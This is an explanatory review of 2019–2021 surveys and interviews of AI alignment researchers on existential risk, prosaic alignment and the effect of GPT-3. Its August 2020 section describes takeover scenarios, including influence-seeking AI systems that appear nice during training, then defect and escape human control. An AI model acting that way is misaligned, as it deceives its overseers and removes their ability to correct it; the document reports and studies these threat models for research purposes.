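# Surveys of AI alignment researchers on risk and research directions, 2019–2021

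## What was being asked, and why does the date of GPT-3 matter?

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Between 2019 and 2021, a few small surveys and interview series recorded what people in the field thought about the danger from advanced AI. The two main surveys date from August 2020 (75 responses) and May 2021 (44 responses). Both were published as informal forum posts, and they gave numerical estimates of views otherwise scattered across essays, comment threads and podcasts.

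The questions and dates of these surveys determine whether they can show how the field has changed, and in particular how much support "prosaic alignment" had before GPT-3. Prosaic alignment means, roughly, working out how to align advanced AI built with today's methods. GPT-3 is the very large language model that OpenAI described in May 2020.

### Catastrophe, alignment, agenda

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, which people could survive. Existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes the usual picture in writing about AI as abrupt events, caused by very advanced systems, that either kill everyone or cripple civilisation beyond recovery. Kasirzadeh objects that this picture leaves out catastrophes that build up slowly from many smaller disruptions.

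The two main surveys asked different questions about existential risk from AI. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) told respondents to suppose that AI had led to a catastrophe, then asked how likely each of five scenarios was, with a sixth option for anything else. In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) asked how likely it was in the first place that the future would turn out drastically worse than it could have been. One question asked about this happening because humanity did too little technical AI safety research, and the other about it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

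In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues defined an AI catastrophe broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The definition includes cases where AI only contributed to the disaster, and cases where humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently short of its potential.

"Alignment" is also ambiguous. The researcher Andrew Critch defines it as getting an AI system to try, or to succeed, in doing what a person or institution wants (Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*). A system that tries to help but blunders is aligned only under the "try" version. Critch also complains that online forums treat alignment, AI safety and the prevention of existential risk as near-synonyms, when safety also covers things like self-driving cars. The surveys mostly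 use the term "technical AI safety research", which Bensinger defined as good technical work on getting highly capable AI systems to produce long-term outcomes that are reliably beneficial.

A research agenda is a programme of work based on a particular view of how alignment could be solved. Studying what a neural network is doing internally is a research topic, and it becomes an agenda once someone explains how it would lead to an AI that people could trust. Two researchers can agree about the size of the risk and back opposing agendas, so a survey about risk does not show which agenda they favoured.

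### The organisations

Six organisations come up again and again, and Bensinger sent the May 2021 survey to people at all of them:

- MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, known for mathematical work on the problem. Bensinger worked there.
- FHI, the Future of Humanity Institute, was a research institute at the University of Oxford concerned with humanity's long-run prospects.
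- CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.
- OpenAI is the San Francisco company that built GPT-3. It began as a non-profit and announced a change to a "capped-profit" company in March 2019.
- DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory in London, known in those years for systems that beat people at games.
- Open Philanthropy was a large funder of the field and also employed researchers of its own.

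### Prosaic alignment and agent foundations

Paul Christiano set out the idea of prosaic alignment in November 2016. He later ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team and by 2021 was at the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). Christiano asked readers to imagine that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do broadly what a human mind can, using essentially the machine learning of the day. He called this "prosaic AGI" and defined it as an AGI that "doesn't reveal any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence" (quoted in *What just happened?*, a retrospective essay by a former OpenAI researcher). Prosaic alignment is the work of aligning such a system. The word "prosaic" describes how people build the system and sets no limit on its intelligence. Christiano had superhuman systems in mind.

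He argued that a researcher in 2016 could already write code that might, with enough computing power and tinkering, become a very capable AI, but that nobody could write comparable code to make that AI pursue its owners' wishes. He thought waiting was unlikely to close this gap, because he was assuming that the AI would be built without any deep new insight that could help. Work on the problem could therefore start at once, and much of it would probably still apply if AGI took some other form.

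Learning from human feedback is the best-known example of such work. People compare two things a system has done and say which they prefer. A second model learns from many of these choices to predict what people will like, and the system then trains to score well on that prediction. Researchers first used the method to teach simple behaviours in toy environments and later applied it to language models, work that contributed to ChatGPT. The essay *What just happened?* criticises this history, arguing that the engineering differed very little from what somebody who only wanted more powerful AI would have done.

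Christiano also had a more ambitious agenda, iterated amplification. It starts with a system that imitates a person. A person then tackles a harder question by handing parts of it to many copies of that system. A new system learns to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats. Christiano hoped that if imitating people is safe, a team of imitators could be far more capable and still safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, objected that this only moves the hard part of the problem into the interactions between the copies.

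Other researchers were working on this too. Five months before Christiano's essay, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had listed five practical problems about accidents in machine-learning systems, such as how to stop a system causing harmful side effects while it pursues its goal. Its authors, including Christiano, worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

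Critch describes agent foundations as the search for basic definitions and theorems about agency, drawing on decision theory, game theory and the study of reasoning under limited resources. For example, suppose an agent has to make a choice while dealing with a program that has read the agent's source code and can predict what it will do. Should the agent treat its choice as something that can still affect the prediction? A researcher models the agent as an idealised mathematical object, asks what rule it should follow, and tries to prove things about the answer. The work need not involve neural networks or training data. Critch guessed that about half of the world's progress in the area happened at MIRI, and also pointed to groups at Duke and Cornell.

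The two camps disagreed about whether prosaic alignment is possible. Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that it probably was not, and that nobody would build an aligned AI without first understanding intelligence much more deeply. Christiano replied that claims of impossibility are very hard to establish, and that if this one were true, the field badly needed to find out. But a researcher's employer was not a reliable sign of their view, since MIRI also had an agenda for aligning advanced machine-learning systems. For that agenda, Taylor et al. (2016) explored eight research areas and insisted that any solution must still work on systems far more capable than the existing ones.

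### Three claims that people run together

"Prosaic alignment was popular" can mean at least three things:

- Alignment researchers should work on the kind of machine learning that exists now.
- Scaling up that machine learning, with more data and more computing power, will produce general intelligence.
- Language models, in particular, will be the route.

A researcher can consistently think alignment work should focus on prosaic AGI without expecting current techniques to scale to AGI. In 2016, Christiano called the chance of prosaic AGI "reasonable", by which he meant more than 10%, and still thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. His case rested on how bad unaligned prosaic AGI would be and how soon it might come. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, from August 2019, Gleave, a CHAI doctoral student, thought safety work was well worth doing but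 gave only a 10–20% chance that small variants of current techniques would lead to AGI.

Even a committed prosaic researcher of that period who believed in scaling could have been quite surprised by what language models turned out to do. When Christiano wrote about prosaic AGI, he thought it would most likely come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score. His example of what could go wrong was an automated company that learns to maximise profit and outgrows its shareholders' control. Gleave's examples of the state of the art in 2019 were AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which all play games.

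*What just happened?* argues that AGI is now much closer and that nobody had to learn anything fundamentally new about intelligence to get this close. But it also expresses excitement about agent foundations as a way to align the neural networks that other people build.

In 2026 the three claims seem to belong together, because language models have become the strongest AI systems and alignment researchers mostly work on them. In 2019 the claims did not yet form a single view that a researcher answering a question could accept or reject.

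### What GPT-3 added

GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), is a neural network that OpenAI trained to predict text. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its kind, excluding "sparse" models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. OpenAI built it much as it had built GPT-2, but made the model bigger and trained it longer on more text.

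People noticed how GPT-3 picked up tasks. Researchers had usually adapted a language model to each new task by training it further on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead put an instruction and a few examples, typically 10 to 100, in GPT-3's input, without changing its parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several, which beat models trained for the task that also had to answer from memory. It could also unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic. Brown and colleagues trained seven smaller versions too, and the benefit from examples often grew with the size of the model. GPT-3 still struggled with some tests, including ones about whether one sentence follows from another.

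According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), participants in a discussion of GPT-3 found it remarkable that its abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its training data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

GPT-3 provided evidence about scaling, and about language models as the systems to scale, but little evidence that anyone could align the result. It still gave people a strong reason to care about prosaic alignment, because it made existing systems look more like early versions of the dangerous ones. Someone who answered a survey after May 2020 may already have changed their mind because of GPT-3, and a single answer doesn't show whether they had.

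May 2020 is also an imperfect dividing line, because some researchers at OpenAI had probably changed their views well before colleagues elsewhere read the GPT-3 paper. According to *What just happened?*, Dario Amodei, who led the push to scale up OpenAI's models, wrote a long unreleased document around 2018 arguing that most of the remaining progress in AI would come from large amounts of computing power. Most people took longer to believe that deep learning would scale up easily.

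### The records in order

Publication dates are misleading here because two of the surveys were published many months after people answered them, so the response dates are the ones to use.

The earliest record is a set of interviews by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) lists five interviewees. The group interviewed Rohin Shah, another CHAI doctoral student, on 6 August 2019 (*Conversation with Rohin Shah*) and Paul Christiano a week later (*Conversation with Paul Christiano*). It interviewed Gleave on 27 August and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on 5 September (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*). The fifth was Ernest Davis.

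That autumn, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Few of these machine-learning researchers would have called themselves alignment researchers.

| When people answered | Record | Who answered | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2019 (four of five interviews) | AI Impacts interviews, summarised by Bergal | 5 researchers inside and outside AI safety | Summary on 3 April 2020 |
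| 16 September–13 October 2019 | Survey by Zhang and colleagues | 524 of 3,030 machine-learning researchers | May 2021 |
| (no survey) | GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues | (no respondents) | May 2020 |
| August 2020 | Survey by Clarke and colleagues | 75 of 135 AI safety and governance researchers | 8 June 2021 |
| November 2020 | Ratings of ten research areas by Critch | Critch alone | 19 November 2020 |
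| 3–26 May 2021 | Survey by Bensinger | 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk | 1 June 2021 |

Both main surveys of alignment researchers came after GPT-3, one by about three months and the other by about a year. The earlier evidence is limited to a survey of a different profession and five interviews with people whom AI Impacts picked because they were relatively optimistic about AI safety.

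Critch's ratings are dated November 2020, but Critch says the views behind them formed mostly over two years of work on a long report about AI research and existential risk, written with David Krueger. CHAI announced that report in May 2020, within days of the GPT-3 paper. The ratings may therefore reflect opinions Critch held before GPT-3, though Critch had half a year to revise them.

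## What did researchers say in 2019, before GPT-3?

Bergal and Robert Long conducted most of the AI Impacts interviews. They sought out prominent researchers, inside and outside AI safety, who were relatively optimistic that advanced AI would turn out safe "by default", without extra effort from the people already worried about it.

These researchers were optimistic by the standards of a pessimistic field. Shah told the interviewers that he was an optimist among alignment researchers but perhaps a pessimist compared with the general public. Christiano thought his estimate of the danger was lower than anyone's at MIRI and higher than almost everyone else's in the world. A reader of Bergal's summary objected to calling people "optimists" if they accepted something like a one-in-ten chance of disaster, and quoted a story about the physicist Enrico Fermi. In 1939 Fermi called a nuclear chain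 reaction a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put it at ten percent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means we may die of it.

The interviewers asked Christiano, Shah, Gleave and Hanson roughly the same question, whether it is valuable for people to spend significant effort on work meant to reduce the risk from advanced AI. Christiano and Gleave said yes. Hanson said that AI would deserve a fair bit of effort eventually, but that now was probably the wrong time. The fifth interviewee, Ernest Davis, is a computer scientist at New York University who studies how programs can represent common sense. *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks* (Long, 2019) describes him as sceptical that the risks from superintelligent AI were large and tractable enough to merit dedicated work. So the five "optimists" were three people who worked on AI safety and two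 outsiders who doubted that it deserved much work, at least for now.

### The numbers and their conditions

Christiano, Shah and Gleave gave probabilities or something like them. Each number answers a slightly different question.

| Interviewee | Answer | What the number describes | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 10% | How much worse the future is, on average, because people fail to align AI | None stated; higher if AI comes soon |
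| Shah | About 90% | AI does not cause human extinction by working against people | Longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) make no further effort |
| Shah | About 70% | "Doom" | AI jumps from below human level to far above it within about a week |
| Gleave | 60–70% | Advanced AI poses "a significant risk of harm" | Somebody builds advanced AI, and no separate safety movement exists |
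| Hanson | No number | The same question as Gleave's | |

Christiano's 10% is a loss of the future's expected value, not a probability of catastrophe. A 10% chance of losing everything and a 20% chance of losing half would both count as 10%. He told AI Impacts that he had made the number up. It covered only the case where people try to build an AI that does what they want but end up with one that isn't trying to do that. He thought that good theory and plenty of informed people might cut the loss to 5%, and that one extra researcher could contribute a thousandth of that improvement. That comes to one part in 20,000 of the future's value, which he considered a good deal.

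Shah's 90% came with several caveats. AI Impacts' summary calls it extremely rough and notes that Shah had not yet adjusted it for other researchers' views. He assumed that the AI safety field vanished but that its existing work remained, as did all the conscientious people in ordinary AI research. He also counted only AI systems that pursue goals of their own. He said he kept forgetting about the possibility that AI slowly replaces people until they lose control of the future, which he still thought entirely possible. Even so, Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, called the figure "unusually large".

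Much of the gap between Gleave's 60–70% and the 10% that Shah left for disaster may come from the wording of the questions. The interviewers asked Shah how likely it was that things would go well, but asked Gleave how likely it was that AI would pose a significant risk of harm. Someone can be certain that there is a significant risk and still expect no harm. In the same conversation, Gleave told AI Impacts that he was reasonably optimistic that things would work out even without a safety community. He guessed that safety work would bring his 60–70% down to 30–40% if the community kept growing at its current pace, and to 10–20% at best.

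Hanson told AI Impacts he feared that people who had heard premature warnings about AI might ignore them when the time really came. He compared this to space colonisation, where enthusiasts have said for fifty years that the time is now and may be ignored when it is.

Nobody could sensibly average these answers. The reasons behind them are more useful, and there the interviewees had a good deal in common.

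### Gradual progress, with repairs along the way

Bergal got the impression that all five expected AI to improve without a sudden jump. Researchers call AI's progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it the "takeoff", and often call a gradual takeoff "slow". Shah disliked that word because gradual progress could still happen quickly. He pictured systems twice as capable as a human, then three times, then four times. He would worry if somebody suddenly deployed a system 10,000 times as capable when the world had only had the twice-as-capable systems for a few months. Gleave could imagine the economy doubling in six months, but he still expected no jump.

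Gleave thought a sudden jump in AI progress was unlikely because the field had advanced through many small tricks and a lot of computing power. A jump would need a sudden deep insight or a sudden large increase in computing, and well-funded organisations were already spending billions on it. Anyone who trained a startling system would probably have trained one nearly as good shortly before.

Hanson made a similar case from the history of innovation, based on "lumpiness", his term for how much of a field's progress comes in a few big pieces. If human-level AI depends on a single discovery and the average wait is two centuries, the chance of it arriving in any given year is one in 200, which is high enough to justify preparing at once. If it depends on a great many small advances, the wait will be within perhaps 10% of two centuries, and the chance of it arriving next year is negligible. Hanson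 thought that most innovation came from many small advances. Citations of research papers follow much the same pattern in every field, with only a small fraction going to the most-cited papers, and the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. He put human-level AI at least a century away.

If progress is gradual, weaker AI systems should fail before lethal ones do, and Shah expected people to learn from those failures. He gave the example of fairness, where a large body of research followed after somebody noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair. He thought an AI could hardly drive humanity extinct without deceiving people, and he would have been very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier, weaker system deceiving people. He also did not expect a race to make developers reckless, because an AI that causes extinction would kill them too, whereas a country can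 gain from threatening its rival with nuclear weapons.

Pessimists could dispute this on two points. Bergal's impression was that MIRI researchers generally expected progress to be fast and possibly discontinuous, and that they expected developers to hack around a problem and put the system back into use. Shah largely conceded that the first point mattered. He would have been far more worried in a world with a sudden jump, which explains his 70%. Gleave had doubts about the second point, as he thought the AI research community had become almost obsessed with flashy results and trusted other kinds of engineers more to get safety right. Yet when the interviewers asked him to weigh his reasons for optimism, he put about 20% of the weight on AI researchers solving the problem naturally and nearly as much on their paying more attention as the problem drew closer.

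Gleave assigned the largest share, about 40%, to doubt about the case for catastrophe. He said an AI trying to destroy humanity might have to outsmart everyone working against it, and would start without property or legal protection. He gave about a 10% chance that the problem was as hard as MIRI thought, in which case there was probably nothing anyone could do.

Christiano relied on a series of what he called "saving throws", a role-playing game term for a last chance to escape harm. There might be no real problem. If there was one, people might cope simply by trying, work out the answer on paper first, or refuse to build the dangerous system. Even an unaligned AI might not be so bad. These chances are correlated, since an incompetent civilisation is likely to fail at several of them, but he thought that strength in one area could make up for weakness in another.

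He also had a general argument against believing that any single problem reduces the future's value by a tenth. If there were a hundred such problems, and each removed a tenth of what the others left, only 0.9^100 of the value would remain, or about one part in 38,000. So if the future is worth much, such problems must be rare. Shah repeated this argument in his newsletter about five months after his own interview, and some readers objected. One compared the situation to falling from a 90-storey building. Most of the expected value lies in the cases where there happens to be a net, so it makes sense to plan for those cases, but the fall is still very likely to be fatal. The objection is sound as a point about probability, and it is another reason not to read Christiano's 10% as a forecast.

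### Why work on the systems that already exist?

Researchers can learn more from today's systems if AI progress is gradual. If the first dangerous AI is only a few steps beyond the best AI of its day, they can look for small versions of its faults now, test fixes, and pass on whatever works. If it comes from a sudden theoretical breakthrough, they can learn much less from current systems, and their first attempt to make it safe has to succeed.

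Christiano and MIRI disagreed in a similar way about breeding animals. MIRI researchers often pointed to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures that pursue other things. Christiano replied that people might well succeed if they tried to breed a friendly, docile animal slightly smarter than themselves, and that the animal could then help with the next one. He understood MIRI to be saying that the animal's friendliness would not survive a radical change in its intelligence or situation, but he didn't see why it would need to survive such a change if each step was small.

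Christiano also gave more practical reasons for working on machine learning. He thought learning would probably play some part in powerful AI, even if other techniques did as well, and that the problems of aligning different kinds of algorithms have parts in common. Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, reports that he expected research on iterated amplification to be useful even if human-level AI looked nothing like the systems of 2019.

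Although he was the best-known advocate of prosaic alignment, he still told AI Impacts that prosaic AI was "about as bad as things would have gotten in terms of alignment", because it involves so much trial and error. But he gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve the alignment problem completely on paper, with no extra engineering needed. He thought the theorists at MIRI would put the chance much lower.

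Hanson also argued that gradual progress is a reason to wait. He compared starting early to asking people in the year 1000 to build up a field to deal with nuclear war. Engineers do anticipate failures that have never happened, such as a particular pipe bursting in a nuclear plant, but they need a concrete design to do it. Until somebody had a concrete AI design to worry about, Hanson thought a hundred people thinking about the problem would be plenty, and ten might be enough. Shah noted that this case more or less implied that he should not be doing his own job, but he agreed with almost all of it.

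Expecting gradual progress is a reason to work on current systems now only if current methods are also reasonably close to the ones that will matter, and the optimists disagreed about whether they were. Hanson thought the AI boom of the 2010s looked like earlier booms. Gleave's 10–20% covered only small variants of current techniques, and he gave 40–50% to an AGI that a typical researcher of 2019 could understand from a PhD thesis without much trouble. Shah was the most confident of the three. He told AI Impacts that there was a 30–40% chance of AGI within two decades using roughly current techniques, and about a 50% chance by any method. (The summary above his transcript is ambiguous and could mean 30–40% of the 50%, which would cut the estimate to 15–20%.) He expected the route to be training on an enormous variety of tasks, probably by reinforcement learning.

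Gleave also told AI Impacts why he doubted that deep learning would keep scaling. Progress seemed slower to him than in 2012 or 2013, and he mentioned "few-shot learning", or picking up a task from a handful of examples, as something researchers still couldn't do well. He was talking mostly about images. Nine months later, OpenAI put "few-shot learners" in the title of its GPT-3 paper. Gleave had said he would expect AGI sooner if something he thought impossible turned out to be easy, so a result like GPT-3 could have shortened his timeline.

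Even Shah, who took current techniques most seriously, had not been doing much that he would call alignment research. He said that for a while he couldn't see any that felt useful. He had instead worked on getting AI researchers to think about how their systems would behave alongside people, and was only then starting to find alignment problems he wanted to switch to.

### How much weight can five optimists bear?

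The interviews don't show how common these views were, since AI Impacts could have found five hopeful people even if nine out of ten in the field had despaired. Two of the three safety researchers were doctoral students at the same Berkeley centre. Nobody from MIRI was interviewed, though the interviewers raised MIRI's arguments with the others.

The interviews show that before GPT-3, capable people in the field expected gradual progress, with problems repaired along the way, for reasons unrelated to language models. Shah still broadly agreed with his interview when he reread it around January 2020. Bergal noticed that much of the reasoning was not very technical. An economist or sociologist might be better able than a safety researcher to say whether developers fix faults or hide them, and whether inventions arrive in large jumps.

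The interviewees also knew little about what their colleagues believed. Shah did not clearly understand why MIRI expected a fast takeoff. Christiano thought that most people found MIRI's view more or less incomprehensible. Gleave was bothered that he didn't know why people in the field had reached such different conclusions about how great the danger was and what research to pursue, and he thanked the interviewers for trying to find out.

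### The wider profession in autumn 2019

Shah had said that information about how AI researchers think about the problems their systems cause could change his mind. Six weeks after his interview, Zhang and colleagues began collecting some of this information by emailing machine-learning researchers.

The survey went to people with papers at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences, and to a group from the 2015 meetings who had answered a similar survey in 2016. One respondent in ten won a $250 gift card. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

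Zhang and colleagues told respondents that AI safety research aims at "making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy", and better at doing what their operators intend. The examples were making algorithms interpretable to humans, helping systems cope with unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and ensuring that a system's behaviour matches its operator's true intentions. Respondents then rated how much the tech industry, universities, governments and others should prioritise such research relative to the time of the survey, on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more". 68% said it should be prioritised more than it was.

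The figure had been 47% in 2016, but the definition of safety research changed between the two surveys. The 2016 version described it as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI instead of improving its abilities, and gave research on long-term existential risks as one example. The 2019 version dropped that example. Some of the 21-point rise may reflect a real change in opinion, and some may have occurred because more machine-learning researchers could recognise their own kind of work in the new definition. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

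This result mildly supports the optimists' argument, which relied on ordinary AI researchers caring about faults. Most respondents at least said that somebody should work on them more. Gleave had cited the backlash against autonomous weapons as a sign that researchers cared what happened to their work. The survey is consistent with that, since 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. But it is easy to favour more safety research in a survey, and the MIRI worry was about what developers do when a repair is expensive and a quick patch seems good enough.

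Zhang and colleagues also compared the respondents with a random sample of 446 non-respondents and found that the respondents were somewhat more junior. A third of the respondents were doctoral students, compared with a fifth of the non-respondents, and 80% worked in academia, compared with 68%. Senior researchers in industry, who would have the most say over whether to patch or repair, were probably under-represented.

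The survey is a much weaker guide to the views of alignment researchers, because Zhang and colleagues chose people who had published at machine-learning conferences, whatever their subject. The August 2020 survey, by contrast, went to people who worked on AI safety and governance. In a separate question, Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was to manage thirteen problems over the next ten years. Human extinction was not on the list. The closest items were making AI "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", which the researchers rated as less important than the American public did, and preventing critical failures such as a power cut lasting several days.

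About 15% of respondents called themselves "very familiar" with AI safety research, and the survey gave having worked on it as an example of that level of familiarity. That could be nearly 80 people, more than answered either of the later surveys of alignment researchers. But under the 2019 definition, someone who made image classifiers harder to fool could choose that answer without having thought about AGI.

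## Which catastrophes did researchers think likeliest in August 2020?

By 2020 the field had several competing stories about how AI could end in catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI, had described the original ones. Critics had since found flaws in them, and other writers had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts that few people had examined closely. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wanted to know which of these stories leading researchers found most plausible. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, they sent an online survey to 135 people, and 75 of them (56%) answered.

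The list included people at CHAI, FHI, MIRI, Open Philanthropy, AI Impacts and Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal. It also included groups concerned with policy or with catastrophic risks in general: CSER at Cambridge, CSET at Georgetown, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Partnership on AI. Some independent researchers also received the survey. OpenAI and DeepMind were not on the list. The answers therefore come from both technical and governance researchers, few of whom worked at the companies building the largest systems.

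### The five scenarios

Besides "other scenarios", the survey offered five options, which Clarke and colleagues chose because earlier discussions had featured them most.

Clarke and colleagues named the first scenario "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's 2014 book. In this scenario, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to take over the world, and the future contains very little that people value. Bostrom's book has many other scenarios, and Clarke and colleagues later decided the name was probably a mistake, but they thought this scenario was the one most readers remembered.

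Two more scenarios came from Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano thought the usual image of a malicious AI taking its creators by surprise was probably wrong, and he wanted to describe something more realistic. He imagined a world where people already use AI widely and have perhaps several years to notice that something is going wrong.

Part 1 describes a failure that Christiano called "going out with a whimper", caused by pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error is a powerful way to reduce reported crime, but it helps much less with preventing crime, which is hard to measure. Discouraging or hiding complaints also reduces reports. Companies can go wrong in the same way by pursuing profit, and legislators by passing laws that merely look helpful. For a while people notice these problems and fix the measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated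 for them to fix unaided, so they give that job to AI systems too, which also pursue something measurable. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really will be getting richer for a time.

Nobody has to die in Part 1 of Christiano's essay, so it describes an existential catastrophe only if people can never escape the situation. Christiano doesn't fully explain why they couldn't. Clarke (2020) tried to do so in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, after about 70 hours of work. A police chief may realise that a predictive algorithm is biased but keep it because dropping it would worsen the department's crime figures and damage the chief's career. Businesses that profit from such systems may lobby against restrictions, and society may come to depend on the systems too heavily to switch them off. Clarke compared this to the British colonisation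 of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns, and trade with the British left the Māori better off at first, but they eventually lost much of their control over their future.

Clarke published this in September 2020, a month after the survey, and admitted finding Part 1 "more confusing and nebulous" than Part 2. Respondents had therefore estimated the probability of a scenario that Clarke, who helped run the survey, was still trying to clarify.

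Part 2 is about AI systems that seek influence. Training amounts to a search through a huge number of possible systems for ones that score well. A system that cared mainly about its own influence would also score well, because doing a job well is a good way to get more responsibility. If people then favour systems that seem nice, they may just select for skill at seeming nice. Such systems would make themselves useful for as long as people could still recover from their failure. Then, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, a few would stop behaving as intended, the disruption would spread to others, and people would lose control for good. This could also happen without much violence, with military leaders giving an order one day and finding that their automated forces didn't carry it out.

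Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, and only a narrow range match what its designers intended, so such systems might be common. But training changes systems gradually, and a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear almost every time even if people tried hard to prevent it.

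In the last two scenarios, people do the damage on purpose. "War" means a war between humans that became an existential catastrophe only because developments in AI made it worse. For example, a country might attack because it fears a rival is about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI. "Misuse" covers other deliberate harm, such as terrorists using AI to design a weapon or a dictatorship using it to crush dissent permanently.

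### Supposing that the worst has happened

The scenario probabilities all assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI has occurred. Christiano's essay similarly describes what happens if people fail to solve alignment, though he said in the discussion below it that he expected them to solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

These probabilities assume that an AI catastrophe happens, so they don't measure how likely researchers thought one was. Suppose two researchers both give War 20%. If one thinks there is a 5% chance of any AI catastrophe and the other thinks there is a 50% chance, they put the chance of a catastrophic AI-driven war at 1% and 10% respectively.

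Clarke and colleagues also asked people not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This rule kept out some pure guesses, but it may have biased the figures upwards. In *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, a later account of what went wrong, Clarke noted that people who have thought about a scenario for longer are likely to take it more seriously. If so, the rule would have inflated the estimates most for the scenarios that the fewest people had studied.

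### No favourite, and a lot of disagreement

The five named scenarios had median estimates of 10% to 12.5%, while "other scenarios" had a median of 20%. The means were 15–18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that no particular scenario came out as the likeliest.

Similar averages can come from people who each think the scenarios are about equally likely, or from people whose strong, opposing opinions cancel out. To tell these apart, Clarke and colleagues calculated the average distance between the answers and their mean. It was 13 percentage points for "Superintelligence" and ranged from 9 to 18 across the six options.

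They offered a benchmark for reading these numbers. Imagine that the respondents had split into six equal camps, each giving 100% to its own option and nothing to the rest. Every option would then have a mean of 16.7%. One person in six would be 83.3 points above the mean and the other five would be 16.7 points below it, so the average distance would be:

(1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) ≈ 28 points

No set of answers with that mean could be more spread out, and if everyone agreed, the distance would be zero. The real answers were between a third and two-thirds of the way from complete agreement to complete polarisation. The respondents disagreed a lot for people who had read many of the same essays.

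The estimates also varied widely. The middle half of those for "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%, and for some options the middle half spanned as much as 31 percentage points. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. Clarke and colleagues also stressed that 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and that 64% gave 10% or less to at least three. These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because somebody who split the probability evenly among six options would give each only about 17%, and a mild preference would be enough to push one below 10%.

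Bensinger asked in the comments whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another. Clarke replied that there were only weak correlations between some scenarios, although the one-hour rule could have hidden stronger ones. So the researchers probably didn't divide into two or three groups, each worried about its own set of scenarios.

Alexander saw a slight tendency for people to worry more about the risks they worked on. Policy researchers were more concerned about war and misuse, and technical researchers about AI systems with the wrong goals. He estimated the difference from the charts as something like 10% versus 15%. People may have chosen to work on the risks that already worried them, or become more worried about those risks by studying them.

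The respondents had little confidence in their own estimates. Clarke and colleagues asked them to rate their certainty from 0 to 6, where 0 meant they had picked answers at random and 6 meant they were as certain as they would be about the odds for a fair die. The median rating was 2.

### Misalignment, and everything else

In "Superintelligence" and both parts of *What failure looks like*, powerful AI systems pursue the wrong goals and end up in control of the future. The median respondent gave these three scenarios a combined probability of 50%.

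The three separate medians can add up to less than 40% because medians don't add up the way means do. Suppose three researchers each give 40% to a different scenario and 5% to each of the other two. The median for every scenario is 5%, but each researcher's total is 50%. Respondents probably agreed more in a similar way about how much of the danger came from misaligned AI than about how it would cause the catastrophe.

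Clarke and colleagues concluded that this kind of concern was still prevalent but far from the only one. The true share for misalignment could be somewhat higher than 50%, because a few of the scenarios respondents wrote in under "other" were variations on the three misalignment scenarios.

Most of the write-in scenarios had no public write-up, but the comments under Christiano's essay give some idea of what else people were worried about. One reader suggested that AI-powered propaganda could make everyone effectively insane, or that groups of people would settle the universe with the help of obedient AI systems, each building a "utopia" that was actually terrible. Christiano agreed that AI could bring many risks like these, but considered them separate from the problem he was describing.

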